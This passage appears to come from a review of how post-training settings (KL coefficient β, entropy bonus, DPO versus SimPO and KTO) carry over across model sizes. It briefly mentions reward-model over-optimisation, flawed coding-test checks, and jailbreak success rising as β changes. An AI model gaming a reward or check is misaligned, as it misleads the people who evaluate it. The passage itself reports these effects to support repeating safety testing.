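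With the KL penalty, β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.000001 gave stable training at all three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). Training with the entropy bonus was much less predictable. At a tenth of that learning rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at all six bonus strengths. Its summaries became much worse, even though it drifted about as far from the starting model as the other two did.

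This suggests that a KL limit that works for one model may be too loose for another, even a larger one. It seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same divergence. But OpenAI used the same reward model for both policies, while Çağatan and Akgün started each reward model from a fine-tuned model. The difference may therefore come from the reward models rather than the policies, and with a single seed it could also be chance.

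The researchers also tried reversing the bonus so that it penalised variety. Coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 prevented over-optimisation in the 1-billion-parameter model, even at the higher learning rate, but none of the six values they tried gave a stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

One proposed explanation for the KL penalty's better record is its fixed reference, which pulls the policy back when it drifts. An entropy bonus has no fixed reference, and it grows as the policy's responses become less probable. A default KL coefficient (β) may therefore carry over between model sizes better than a default entropy coefficient or a fixed KL limit, at least on this summarisation task.

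### Does the best training method stay the same?

The choice of algorithm can also be a default. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics using the same code, data and learning rate for each algorithm. The table shows test accuracy for four of the algorithms. KTO learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference policy and averages each answer's log-probability over its tokens.

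| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. A developer who chose a method by testing on a small model would have rejected the one that scored highest on the large model.

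Much of this reversal comes from formatting. The test counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote it in the required format, which is also why the 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% on it but 62.9% on a more flexible check. At 7 billion parameters, the flexible check lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raised supervised fine-tuning's by 3.9, which shrank the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

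The choice of β may explain some of SimPO's poor results on the smaller models. Li set β to 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens and SimPO averages them. SimPO also had a target margin of 0.5 between the preferred and rejected answers. At β = 0.1, meeting that margin requires a gap of 5 nats per token, so the preferred answer's tokens have to be about 150 times as probable on average as the rejected answer's. That is an extreme target, and a larger β would have made it easier to reach.

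Li also compared 20 versions of DPO, including SimPO, but only at 1.5 billion parameters, so the comparison cannot show whether their ranking changes with model size. Each version used its published default settings and five seeds. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The others may still differ from DPO, because after correcting for 19 comparisons, a version needed a lead of roughly 6 points to count as significant, and the best version led by 4.1.

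The ranking did not carry over to harder problems either. At 1.5 billion parameters, five of the methods differed by 19.3 points on the grade-school test but by only 0.5 on competition mathematics. The 0.5-point difference is smaller than the sampling error of a single score, so the methods' order on competition mathematics means little.

In Li's study, most methods at first gave exactly the same accuracy with every seed, because the code never passed the seed to the part that shuffles the data. After Li fixed this, two DPO runs on the 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4%. A developer who sees no variation between seeds should suspect a bug before concluding that the setting is stable.

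### A rule based on whether answers can be checked

Some researchers suggest choosing β by the type of reward instead of copying a number. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* recommends β = 0 when correct answers are available and the reward includes accuracy. Otherwise, it recommends starting with a small value such as 0.05, then adjusting it based on an AI judge's accuracy ratings on held-out questions rather than on training reward.

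The paper also lists signs that β is too low: answers use increasingly similar wording while their accuracy falls, answers become shorter or less varied, or the KL divergence grows rapidly. Developers can check for these signs without a gold reward for every response.

The rule is sensible, but the evidence for the numbers is limited. The researchers used β = 0.05 for long answers, and accuracy changed little, falling from 61% before training to 59% after it on one dataset. They did not report results for other values on that task. Their example of collapse came from supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show what would have happened at β = 0. On short factual questions, a model trained only for consistency, with no KL penalty, became more accurate.

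A small held-out set is enough to detect a collapse but not to distinguish similar values of β. Reliably telling 59% accuracy from 61% would take about 9,400 questions per model. The first half of the rule also depends on the check being sound, and UK AISI's coding tests were not.

### Would a default that trains well also be safe?

These studies cannot answer that question. Huang and colleagues, and Çağatan and Akgün, measured an AI judge's preference between summaries. Paglieri and colleagues measured progress in a game, Li measured accuracy, and the consistency study measured accuracy and agreement between answers. Zhang and colleagues included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, in their main comparison but not in their comparison of β values.

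Changing β within a range that has little effect on these measures may still affect safety. In Shen and colleagues' jailbreak tests, doubling β from 0.005 to 0.01 nearly quadrupled the number of successful attacks. Paglieri and colleagues' agent made similar progress when β was doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. The two experiments used different tasks and codebases, but they show why a developer who adopts a default because of its training results still has to repeat the safety tests on the new model.
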